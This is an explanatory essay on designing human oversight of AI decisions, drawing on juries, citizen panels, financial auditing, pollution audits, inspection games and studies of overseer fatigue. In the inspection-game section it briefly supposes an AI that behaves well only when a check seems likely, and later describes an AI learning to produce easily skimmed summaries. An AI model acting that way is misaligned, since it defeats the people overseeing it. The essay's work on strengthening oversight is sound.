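In US state courts, 9% of the people called for jury duty in 2007 failed to respond or appear, according to *Preserving the Future of Juries and Jury Trials*. The share rose to 14% in 2019 and 16% in 2022. CBS News' *What happens when you skip jury duty?* reports a higher rate in California, where about 2.7 million of the 10.6 million people summoned in one year did not appear.

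Not everyone who is summoned and doesn't serve is avoiding jury duty. In Harris County, Texas, nonresponse reached 48% in 2022, and NCSC's *Report recommends ways courts can increase juror response and participation* (2024) explains that many people had never received the summons. Others are ineligible or have a valid excuse. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett's *Performance Measures for Jury Operations* (2023) found that in courts that send a single mailing, about 45% of summonses produce someone who is qualified and available.

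Courts seldom punish people who skip jury duty. About a fifth of California's counties impose no penalties, and San Francisco's jury commissioner told CBS News that issuing fines would cost too much. The San Francisco court instead tried paying jurors $100 a day, up from $15, and reported that fewer people failed to appear and that the jury pool became more diverse. The court paid jurors for attending, whatever their verdict, so the money mainly helped them afford to serve.

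Even weakly enforced summonses reach people whom invitations miss. The organizers of Climate Assembly UK, a panel on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, invited 30,000 households and got 1,727 volunteers. According to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, 63% of the volunteers had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of the population. The organizers corrected for this by choosing 110 members to match the country on seven characteristics, including education and views on climate. But quotas can't correct for differences that nobody measures, such as how much spare time people have.

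### How well jurors judge

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared the juries' verdicts in 3,576 criminal trials with the verdicts the judges said they would have given. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials in four places.

| | 1950s | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
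| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury would convict | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. (Both studies split hung juries evenly between conviction and acquittal.) These rates are less impressive than they look, because most defendants were convicted. If the judges and juries in the later study had chosen verdicts at random but convicted as often as they did, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that either was right, and the judges knew that their own answers would have no effect.

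Eisenberg and colleagues found little evidence that complex evidence or law explained the disagreements between judges and juries. Juries wanted stronger evidence than judges did before they convicted. When judges rated the evidence at four on a seven-point scale, they would have convicted in about 65% of cases, while juries convicted in about half. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a higher threshold than a lower d′, which would mean juries were worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. An oversight body therefore has to choose the burden of proof carefully. If jurors must be sure that an AI is wrong before they overrule it, they may let many errors stand.

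Jurors still have trouble with large amounts of evidence. *Jury Research in America* describes older studies in which people found such evidence very hard to recall, though discussion improved what the group remembered. Discussion seldom changed the outcome, since the majority on the first ballot won about 90% of the time.

### What service does to jurors

Brief compulsory service may strengthen people's sense of civic duty. *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (Gastil, Deess and colleagues, 2008) collected records of 13,237 jurors from eight US counties and parishes and matched 65% of them to voting histories. It compared jurors who deliberated with those whose trials ended early, for example because of a mistrial.

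Deliberating in a criminal case raised later turnout by roughly four to seven percentage points among people who had previously voted in fewer than half of elections. The researchers found no significant effect on frequent voters, on jurors in civil cases, or on alternates, who hear the evidence but don't deliberate. Deliberation therefore seems to matter more than attending the trial.

The evidence for this effect is modest. For juries that reached a verdict, the effect was statistically significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10), and trials that end early may differ from other trials. An AI oversight jury might also resemble a civil jury more than a criminal one. Gastil and colleagues suggest that civil cases inspire jurors less because they are more technical and concern private disputes. In *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, Hans, Gastil and Feller studied seven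 states and found no overall rise in civic engagement after civil jury service.

### Why members of a large panel may study less

Suppose a panel votes, without discussion, on whether an AI's decision was wrong. Members who study the file are right 80% of the time, and members who don't can only guess. One person's vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split.

A member's vote decides the outcome only when the other members split evenly. If each of them is right 80% of the time, the probability of an even split is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, on a panel of three and 252 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.026, on a panel of eleven. Studying raises a member's own accuracy by 30 percentage points, so it raises the panel's accuracy by 9.6 points on the panel of three but only 0.8 on the panel of eleven. A member of the larger panel therefore has about one-twelfth as much reason to study.

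Free-riding is partly self-limiting, because a member's vote matters more when the others are guessing. The table shows how many members would study under the model in Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016), *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*. The effort of studying is expressed as a share of what a correct decision is worth to each member.

| | Panel of three | Panel of eleven |
|---|---|---|
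| Members who study if it costs 3% | All | About 68% |
| Panel's accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Members who study if it costs 8% | All | None |
| Panel's accuracy | 90% | 50% |

When studying takes little effort, the large panel is slightly more accurate, but more than twice as many people have to study. When studying takes a lot of effort, the large panel is no more accurate than a coin flip.

Theorists have studied how large a committee should be. Mukhopadhaya showed in 2003 that a larger jury can do worse than a smaller one when members have to make an effort to learn. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that the losses from having too many members may be small. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) recommends a small committee of at least two members.

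The voting rule also affects how often a panel catches errors. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, showed that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member is accurate enough. If seven people each independently recognize an error 80% of the time, a simple majority will recognize it 97% of the time, but all seven will do so only 21% of the time.

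People seem to free-ride less than this theory predicts. Bhattacharya and colleagues put 368 students into groups to guess the color of a hidden jar. Each student could spend eight points on a clue that was right 70% of the time, and everyone in the group earned 100 points if the majority guessed correctly.

| Group size | Bought a clue: theory | Bought a clue: experiment | Group was right: experiment |
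|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 58% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 0% | 51% | 71% |
| 13 | 0% | 46% | 76% |

Larger groups did better because many people paid for the clue even when their vote was unlikely to matter. When the clue was always right, people behaved much more as the theory predicted. The share who bought the clue fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, and accuracy fell from 99% to 95%.

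The students could not talk to each other, and the researchers avoided words like "jury" that might have suggested a civic duty. Real jurors do talk to each other, and they have a civic duty. Conversation could encourage free-riding, since a juror can learn from someone who paid attention, but it also exposes a juror who can't discuss the evidence. Jurors also have to be in the courtroom anyway, so paying attention takes less extra effort. An oversight jury can reduce free-riding further by having jurors write down a verdict and a reason before they talk.

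### Panels that check officials

*Sortition* means choosing people by lot for a public task. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg (2024) argues that randomly chosen citizens should oversee officials rather than write laws. Writing laws involves so many connected choices that beginners would need long training, which would give their trainers a lot of influence.

Bagg instead proposes citizen oversight juries, each of which would spend a few days or weeks answering one yes-or-no question, such as whether the officials who approved a merger favored a company at the public's expense. Service would be compulsory, opposing sides would present the evidence, and the law would set the burden of proof in advance. An appeal could trigger a review, or reviews could be automatic for large decisions. The jury might overturn a decision or send it to judges or experts for further review.

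The case for these juries is that powerful interests can influence career officials by affecting who gets appointed, offering officials good jobs later, or benefiting from assumptions that both share. Choosing jurors by lot keeps those interests from affecting appointments, and people who serve for a week have no career in the role to protect. Jurors are also less likely to share officials' assumptions. These advantages would apply to overseeing AI, where regulators may hope to work for the companies they regulate.

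*Constituency juries* (2025) proposes a more regular form of oversight. Randomly chosen constituents would hear their elected representative account for his or her actions, and could impose a sanction. The official responsible for a city's AI could face a similar jury.

Most existing citizens' assemblies recommend policy instead. DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes them, wants assemblies to shape the rules for AI but says it has no active project on this. An assembly could help a city decide when AI may end someone's benefits. Checking whether the AI follows that rule is a narrower task, closer to what Bagg proposes.

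### An oversight jury for the housing office

In the smaller housing office described earlier, AI ends eight benefits a day because of income, or about 500 a quarter. A named official decides each month whether it may continue. Suppose the city allows at most five wrongful decisions a quarter. A jury could check the official's judgment:

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Size | Seven jurors and two alternates |
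| Term | One week, four juries a year |
| Question | Did the AI wrongly end more than five benefits last quarter? |
| Cases | Up to 12 files that a publicly funded challenger believes are wrong |
| Expert help | One expert for each side, notes, written instructions and questions from jurors |
| Decision | A majority vote on each file, after private written verdicts and discussion |
| Power | To suspend the AI's income decisions for up to 60 days |

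The challenger has to choose the files, because 12 random ones would contain an average of only 0.12 errors even if the AI's error rate were at the city's limit. Jurors would lose interest and learn almost nothing. Using disputed files avoids this problem, but only because other people have already looked for errors, using appeals, random audits and cases where caseworkers disagreed with the AI. The jury therefore can't replace those people.

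If the office expected to excuse three people because of conflicts of interest, it would have to question 12 to seat nine. American courts use on average a quarter of their qualified and available jurors. At that rate, the office would have to send about 107 summonses. Meeting the 72% benchmark that Hannaford-Agor and Moffett describe would cut that to about 37. Paying nine people $100 a day would cost $4,500 a week. The challenger and the experts would probably cost far more.

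**Technical difficulty.** Caseworkers in this office often missed errors in long income calculations. Jurors would have an easier task, because the challenger would point to the alleged error and the office would answer. A persuasive expert could still mislead the jurors. Bagg thinks worries about jurors and expert testimony are overstated, and the judge–jury studies give that view some support. But those studies covered felony trials, not disputes about whether a computer program contains a hidden flaw.

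The office can test this before giving juries any power by showing two juries the same files, including some whose correct outcome it has already established. If the juries often disagree or get the known cases wrong, the question is too hard for them or the presentation is poor.

A jury that meets once a quarter can't stop an AI from deleting records today. Automated checkers and staff on duty have to handle urgent decisions, while juries review what happened and whether the system should continue. Suspending the system also takes preparation, because people have to take over its work. If each income case takes a caseworker two hours, eight cases a day would occupy two full-time caseworkers, who must still have the skill to decide them.

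**Jurors depend on whoever briefs them.** Hearing from opposing sides reduces this danger, but both sides may rely on records from the company that built the AI. If they use similar AI models to prepare their arguments, they may also miss the same flaw. The challenger therefore needs direct access to the files and logs, and enough money to investigate them. The office should not choose the challenger or be able to cut its budget.

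Bagg worries most that a new body with the power to block decisions will obstruct useful reforms. At the housing office, a jury might suspend an AI that makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers who replace it. The time limit reduces that risk, and the city could base its error limit on how often caseworkers are wrong on comparable cases.

### Compelling experts to review

Some AI work is too technical for randomly chosen citizens, but an organization can also compel experts to serve. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, does this to get enough reviewers for research papers. According to CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), every paper that year needed at least one author willing to review, and anyone with three or more papers had to review, with some exemptions.

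The rule coincided with a large increase in reviewers. Gan and Gan report that the number more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while submissions rose by 59.8%. But the rule did not cover area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number rose by only 31.9%, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12.

Having more reviewers doesn't guarantee careful reviews. For the 2026 ICLR conference, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, and the organizers worried that many were leaving the work to AI (ICLR, 2026). They ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The detectors make mistakes, and a reviewer may use AI to polish a sound judgment, so the area chairs still had to assess quality themselves. The organizers did not publish a comparison of compelled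 and willing reviewers, so it's unclear whether compulsion made reviews worse.

Penalties are also hard to design. ICLR removes people who repeatedly write poor reviews from the pool, which may suit those who never wanted to review. ICML, another large AI conference, may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects the job. That threat works only on reviewers who want to publish there, and it can punish coauthors who did nothing wrong.

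People can also avoid the duty. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who was reviewing. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to one such paper, but acknowledges that this may tempt people to add a qualified reviewer as an author in name only.

These reviewers get much less support than jurors. They wrote more than four reviews each on average, usually alongside their ordinary work, and nobody could see whether they had read the paper. An agency that compels specialists to check AI could instead bring a few of them together for a week, give them one system to examine without AI help, and have them question each other before they report. The agency would get fewer reviews, but the specialists would find it harder to hand the work to an AI.

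## Using professional checkers and checking them in turn

Unlike specialists who review AI for a week, financial auditors have careers that depend on checking well. They are paid to doubt company accounts even though most are sound, so auditing is the existing profession closest to overseeing reliable AI.

Auditors need a license, and professional standards set out the evidence they must gather before they sign off on a company's accounts. They can't examine every transaction, so they test a sample and look harder where mistakes are more likely. They must also exercise *professional skepticism*, which means questioning what they are told without assuming either honesty or dishonesty. Investors can sue an auditor who carelessly approves false accounts, and regulators can fine or ban the auditor. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an outside body created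 in 2002, inspects samples of auditors' work.

The most useful part of PCAOB inspections for AI oversight may be their standard of evidence. Inspectors fault an auditor who signed without enough evidence, even if the accounts were correct. A housing office could similarly ask what each caseworker examined before approving a decision, since careful and careless caseworkers get nearly the same results when the AI is reliable.

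### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Standards do little if auditors gain by ignoring them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must send the regulator a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but the measurements for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

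The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
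- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
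| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Plants seem to have responded to honest reports mainly when a penalty was likely.

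The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. But every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. The changes may also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the measurements.

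### What the latest US inspections found

American companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB's inspections are an important safeguard. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) describes the PCAOB's review of parts of 780 company audits. In 23% of them, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 38% a year earlier.

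| Type of audit firm | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Unaffiliated US firms with more than 100 such clients | 52% | 18% |
| Unaffiliated US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

These figures don't give the failure rate for all audits, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects for their risk and only some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). According to the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, a deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong.

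George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the largest firms improved so much. He notes in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the government had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also privately challenge findings before publication. Penalties also became rarer. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July, and five afterwards (Cornerstone Research, 2026).

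Kramer admits that the case is speculative. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Favors to the four largest firms can't explain why the rate fell even further at some smaller ones. More lenient inspections for everyone could explain this, but they would probably have helped the non-US network firms too. Worldwide, regulators found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected at the six largest networks in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026).

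The PCAOB says it is still working out what caused the improvement. It could test for leniency by having current inspectors reexamine some audits from 2023 without seeing the original findings.

### Why trained auditors miss things

The PCAOB lists possible causes of deficient audits, including unrealistic time budgets, heavy workloads, staff turnover and too much reliance on the previous year's approach. The last cause resembles automation complacency, because people have a reason not to look again when a method worked last year.

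Being paid by clients can also affect judgment outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Supervisors can discourage skepticism without meaning to. Research summarized by IFAC, the international accountants' federation, found that supervisors gave good evaluations to staff who followed up a suspicious item and found a misstatement, but marked them down if the item had an innocent explanation. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* and tried unsuccessfully to reduce it. AI overseers would often face this penalty, because most of their suspicions would turn out to be wrong.

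Rewarding such suspicions can backfire. In three experiments described by NC State (2021), rewarding auditors for justified skepticism that had found nothing made them less skeptical on later tasks that did contain warning signs. The researchers think the auditors saw the reward as an unexpected gain and then avoided risks. If surprise is the problem, an office might do better to treat well-founded flags as a routine part of the job.

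Rotating auditors regularly can stop them from becoming too close to a client. But Gujarat already barred an audit firm from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. In the United States, three former heads of the markets regulator supported mandatory rotation in 2002, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

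An audit firm assigns a second reviewer to check an audit before it is final. Under a milder rule, that reviewer can't have led either of the client's two previous audits, according to Accounting Today's *Audit deficiencies rising, despite quality reviews*. Inspectors still found many failings in these second reviews.

Rotation also discards knowledge of the client, and the PCAOB's list of causes includes inexperience with a client's business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new auditor catches 50% of errors in the first year and 70% in each later year. The average catch rate is 63% over a three-year term and 67% over a six-year term. The shorter term is worthwhile only if the added familiarity of a longer term would lower the catch rate by more than those few points.

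Rotating AI overseers could weaken their friendships with the supplier's staff, but it would do little about complacency if everyone has learned to trust the same AI. An office that rotates people should replace a few at a time, so that someone who knows the system's past failures is always there.

### Why good behavior removes the reason to inspect

Even an honest and skilled inspector has little reason to check if violations are rare. Game theorists study this problem as the *inspection game*.

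Suppose a check costs an inspector $20, always finds any violation, and is worth $1,000 when it does. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 2% of plants are violating the rules, since 0.02 × $1,000 = $20. A violation saves the plant $100 but brings a $500 fine if the inspector finds it. Violating is worthwhile only if the chance of a check is below 20%.

If every plant obeyed, the inspector would stop checking. Plants would then start violating, and the inspector would have a reason to start checking again. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to check 20% of the time and the plants to violate 2% of the time.

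Doubling the fine would not reduce violations in this model. It would let the inspector deter plants with half as many checks, but violations would stay at 2% because that rate depends on what the inspector gains and spends. Halving the cost of a check would cut violations to 1%. If a less skilled inspector found only half the violations, the violation rate would rise to 4% and the inspector would have to check 40% of the time.

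A regulator can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it inspects 25% of plants whatever happens, a violation saves a plant $100 but costs it $125 in expected fines, so plants obey. But the inspectors then find nothing, so the regulator must pay them for checking and make sure they do it.

The game fits companies that might skimp on safety tests if nobody checks. It could also fit an AI that behaves well only when a check seems likely, although a fine would deter its owner and not necessarily the AI. But many AI errors aren't strategic. An automated checker that applies an outdated rule will make the same mistakes whether or not anyone inspects it. Inspections can't deter those mistakes, but they let people catch and correct them.

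The game does fit the overseers. A caseworker who approves a file unread saves the $20 worth of effort assumed earlier. If the office redoes 5% of files and can tell which ones the caseworker skipped, getting caught must cost the caseworker more than $400 to deter skipping. If it redoes 20%, the threshold falls to $100. A well-paid job gives people something to lose, at least while they need the income.

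### A procedure for checking the overseers

The larger housing office, where ten caseworkers review 50,000 AI decisions a year, could adapt the Gujarat system:

1. **Assignment.** A separate city agency assigns cases at random. The housing office and the AI's supplier have no say in who reviews what.
2. **Pay.** A central fund pays a fixed rate that covers careful reading, whatever the verdict. Any bonus for catching seeded errors comes on top.
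3. **Evidence.** The caseworker records a few facts from the original documents, such as who signed the lease and when the tenant moved in. The facts differ from case to case and don't appear in the AI's summary.
4. **Re-checking.** The agency redoes a random 5% of cases without warning. The re-checker works from the original documents and doesn't see the caseworker's answers.
5. **Consequences.** Someone who read the file but missed an error gets training. Someone who repeatedly records wrong facts works under supervision until they pass a new test. Someone who invents facts loses the license, and the agency reopens their recent cases.

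The recorded facts are essential because AI errors are rare. In Gujarat, more than 40% of true readings in the comparison group were above the limit, so repeat visits quickly exposed false reports. The office's 2,500 re-checks a year would include only two or three real AI errors, too few to judge ten people by. But each re-check offers several recorded facts to compare. If a caseworker left one file in 20 unread, about 12 of those files would be among the 250 re-checked for that person.

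Matching facts show that someone read the file, but not that they judged it well. The office still needs seeded errors to measure the quality of their judgment. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theory by Rahman that uses a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In Gujarat, repeat visits could replace such tests because pollution varied enough on its own.

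The agency should also decide for itself which checks to re-check. In April 2026, the PCAOB's chair proposed using audit firms' own risk assessments to help select audits for inspection, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know where their problems are, but using their assessments gives them some influence over where inspectors look. A random sample limits that influence and lets the agency compare results from year to year.

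### Who checks the re-checkers

The re-checkers need checking too, and so on, but the extra work is manageable because each layer can be much smaller than the one it checks. If every layer redoes 5% of the previous layer's work, 50,000 reviews lead to 2,500 re-checks, then 125, then about six. All the extra layers together add only 5.3% to the work.

A harder problem is that every layer might share a weakness. Re-checkers might use the same AI as the caseworkers, or answer to a mayor who wants good results. The dispute over the PCAOB shows that a regulator at the top can lose public trust while its reported results improve.

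The top layer therefore needs evidence from outside the chain. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution directly instead of relying only on audit reports. A city could track successful appeals, publish the re-check results, and let the oversight jury described earlier question the agency. These measures may miss a fault nobody has imagined, but they don't require an endless series of inspectors.

### Training auditors when AI does the junior work

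Auditors traditionally learn by doing simple checks under supervision, and AI may take over many of those checks. The pandemic offers some evidence of what can happen when that training weakens. Audit firms told the PCAOB that remote work and too little in-person training for people hired from 2020 onward contributed to a surge of deficiencies in 2021 and 2022. The firms had an interest in blaming the pandemic, and the PCAOB replied that senior staff were responsible for training and supervision. Still, the timing suggests that poor training can take a year or two to show up in inspections.

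Re-checking could replace some of the lost junior work. A newcomer could decide a case from the original documents without AI, an experienced re-checker could then do the same, and the two could compare their reasons. With 2,500 re-checks a year, the housing office could give seven newcomers 325 practice cases each, the number assumed earlier. A team of ten that replaces one or two people a year should need to train far fewer newcomers than that.

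Newcomers' answers should not count as re-checks until they qualify, so the office would have to pay both the newcomer and a qualified re-checker for each case. At two hours a case, each newcomer would spend 650 hours on decisions that someone else also makes. If the office cut those hours because they produced nothing extra, it would save money at first but run short of qualified re-checkers when its experienced staff left.

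## Making the daily work worth doing

Experienced overseers may leave because of the job itself, and those who stay may stop trying. An office can address this by redesigning the job, whether it relies on professionals, volunteers or people chosen by lot.

### Five marks of good oversight work

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked students' test answers. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. When they designed a better screen, two of the four groups left out the option to accept or reject each mark because it drew people back into grading.

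The researchers compared these experiences with an existing model of good work, which has five features whose initials spell SMART. These features overlap with the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness described earlier. The last column is partly inferred, since the workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught.

| Mark | What the overseer has | How oversight can fail without it |
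|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied problems that call for judgment | Attention drifts and errors get through |
| Mastery | A clear role, an understanding of the AI, and feedback | People redo the AI's work, check the wrong things or never learn what they missed |
| Autonomous | Some choice over when and how to check | People follow the routine even when something outside it looks wrong |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues and the people affected | Nobody compares cases, so a repeated fault looks like a series of accidents |
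| Tolerable | A manageable load and no conflicting duties | People skim, or approve a decision because their other duties depend on it |

Poor job design can also change what overseers are trying to do. Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires "fitting intentions", meaning the overseer wants to reduce risks and gives proper weight to everyone's interests. An overseer may lack these intentions because of low motivation, a conflict of interest or ill will. They also warn that people in badly designed jobs may override correct outputs just to feel needed.

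But enjoyable work isn't always good oversight. Some workshop participants preferred to check the easiest or most fun answers. One found meaning in saving students from failing unfairly and thought that extra points did no harm. That person had a better experience than the rest of the group, but would have missed errors in the students' favor.

### Three months of reading an AI's conversations

The field study of eight tutors mentioned earlier shows how such a job develops over time. The tutors worked on a university statistics course in which 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. Faas and colleagues attended 12 weekly meetings, held workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

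The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they called the reviewing "tedious" and "like a chore". They felt cut off from the students and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Another described commenting on the assistant's mistakes as "a dopamine hit", so the task could be rewarding when it seemed to matter.

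In week nine, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Tutors valued the control, and the work felt less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | It created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | One tutor found it useful but wanted comments more often |
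| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to take cases to colleagues |
| Student messages | Let tutors write to a student about a problem | Some tutors could act more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the AI | Changed the assistant's behavior based on the tutors' comments | Tutors liked seeing a result but wanted it to happen continuously |

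The filter and peer sharing helped most. Tutors had already been passing anonymized conversations to one another through private channels, so peer sharing met an existing need. The questionnaire results were less clear, as all but one tutor rated the task equally sociable or less sociable after the changes. Sharing may have made them notice how little contact the task offered.

After 12 weeks, all eight tutors still raised doubts about their impact. Their doubts were reasonable, because the course had used their comments to change the assistant only once. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them shape the assistant. A better on-screen display would not have helped, because the comments mostly had no effect to show.

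The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that they had marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite in another. Software can reveal such inconsistencies, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. Otherwise, whichever tutor reads the conversation makes that decision.

The study covered only eight people on one course, and they used the new screen for about three weeks. It had no comparison group, and the tutors' other work probably grew toward the end of term. It measured how the tutors felt about the job but not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. The filter could have made oversight worse if tutors chose interesting conversations and missed faults in the dull ones. An office should therefore assign most reviews at random and let people choose only some of their work.

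Several tutors valued what they learned from the assistant. That made the task more rewarding, but Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn their standards from an AI may become less able to judge it independently.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, which Faas and colleagues cite, is about the danger, described earlier, of taking the blame for a failure without control over it. Some graders in the 2025 workshops also felt this danger. One said that somebody had to be responsible for the grade and it couldn't be the AI.

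People seem to notice when they have control in name only. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment by some of the same researchers, participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

Sterz and colleagues say effective oversight requires the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge, control over one's own actions, and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility. If an office can't fairly blame a caseworker for a missed error because the file was unreadable or the stop button didn't work, it should conclude that nobody was effectively overseeing that decision. The law may assign liability differently.

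Holding people accountable can make them more careful, but it can also discourage them from objecting. If caseworkers must write a report whenever they overrule the AI but can approve its decisions with a click, approval is easier to defend and takes less time. Their office can correct this by asking for the same short record whether they approve or overrule.

### Too much work and too little

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioral scientist Hallsworth writes that people can wear themselves out checking large amounts of plausible AI output whose reasoning they can't inspect, or become passive when they approve nearly everything. A caseworker might experience both problems in one day, struggling through 30 complicated files in the morning and then being too tired to care about 30 routine ones in the afternoon.

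Exhausted people need fewer systems to supervise and some time away from AI, but bored people need harder problems and more practice. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12% more mental fatigue. Workers who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. An office that responds to boredom by assigning more approvals could therefore leave people both bored and exhausted.

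Mitchell and colleagues sum up the long-term danger as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how tired overseers could make the AI worse. If developers treat quick approvals as evidence of good work and train the AI on them, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful checking even less likely.

Besides the rotation and unaided practice described earlier, they propose enforced breaks, sharing long tasks among several people, and grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them as a whole. They would stop rewarding people for how much they approve, and would keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the overseer's role.

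They also suggest looking for signs that attention is fading. Review times might fall while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer might stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. This monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to appear attentive by leaving a file open without reading it. An office could use these signs to offer someone a break or a lighter workload, and leave the data out of decisions about pay. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test this combination of measures, so an office would have to check whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

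### When importance isn't enough

Believing that their work is important may not be enough to make overseers tolerate a bad job. In early 2014, the US Air Force announced that officers responsible for keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests.

The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) reported that the investigation into cheating had implicated 100 officers and cleared nine of them. Some had sent or received answers, while others had known about the cheating and said nothing. The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt pressure to score 100%, and commanders sometimes based promotions on the scores alone. According to the general in charge, none of the officers needed the answers to pass.

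An officer at a Wyoming missile base told Michigan Public (2014) he had heard that a score of 90 made him a "D student". According to the investigators' report, quoted in the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, 60% of survey respondents believed their squadron's leaders knew of improper behavior. None of the trainees in a group of 15 wanted to be a missile officer.

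The Department of Defense (2014) also commissioned an outside team to examine its nuclear forces. The team's *Independent Review* covered three issues relevant to oversight work.

**Morale.** The reviewers found deep pride and commitment, and missile crews believed their duty was essential to national security. But the crews saw little reward for doing it, and people throughout the nuclear forces doubted that senior leaders valued the mission as much as they claimed. An official study in April 2011 had reported similar feelings among missile crews, according to PBS.

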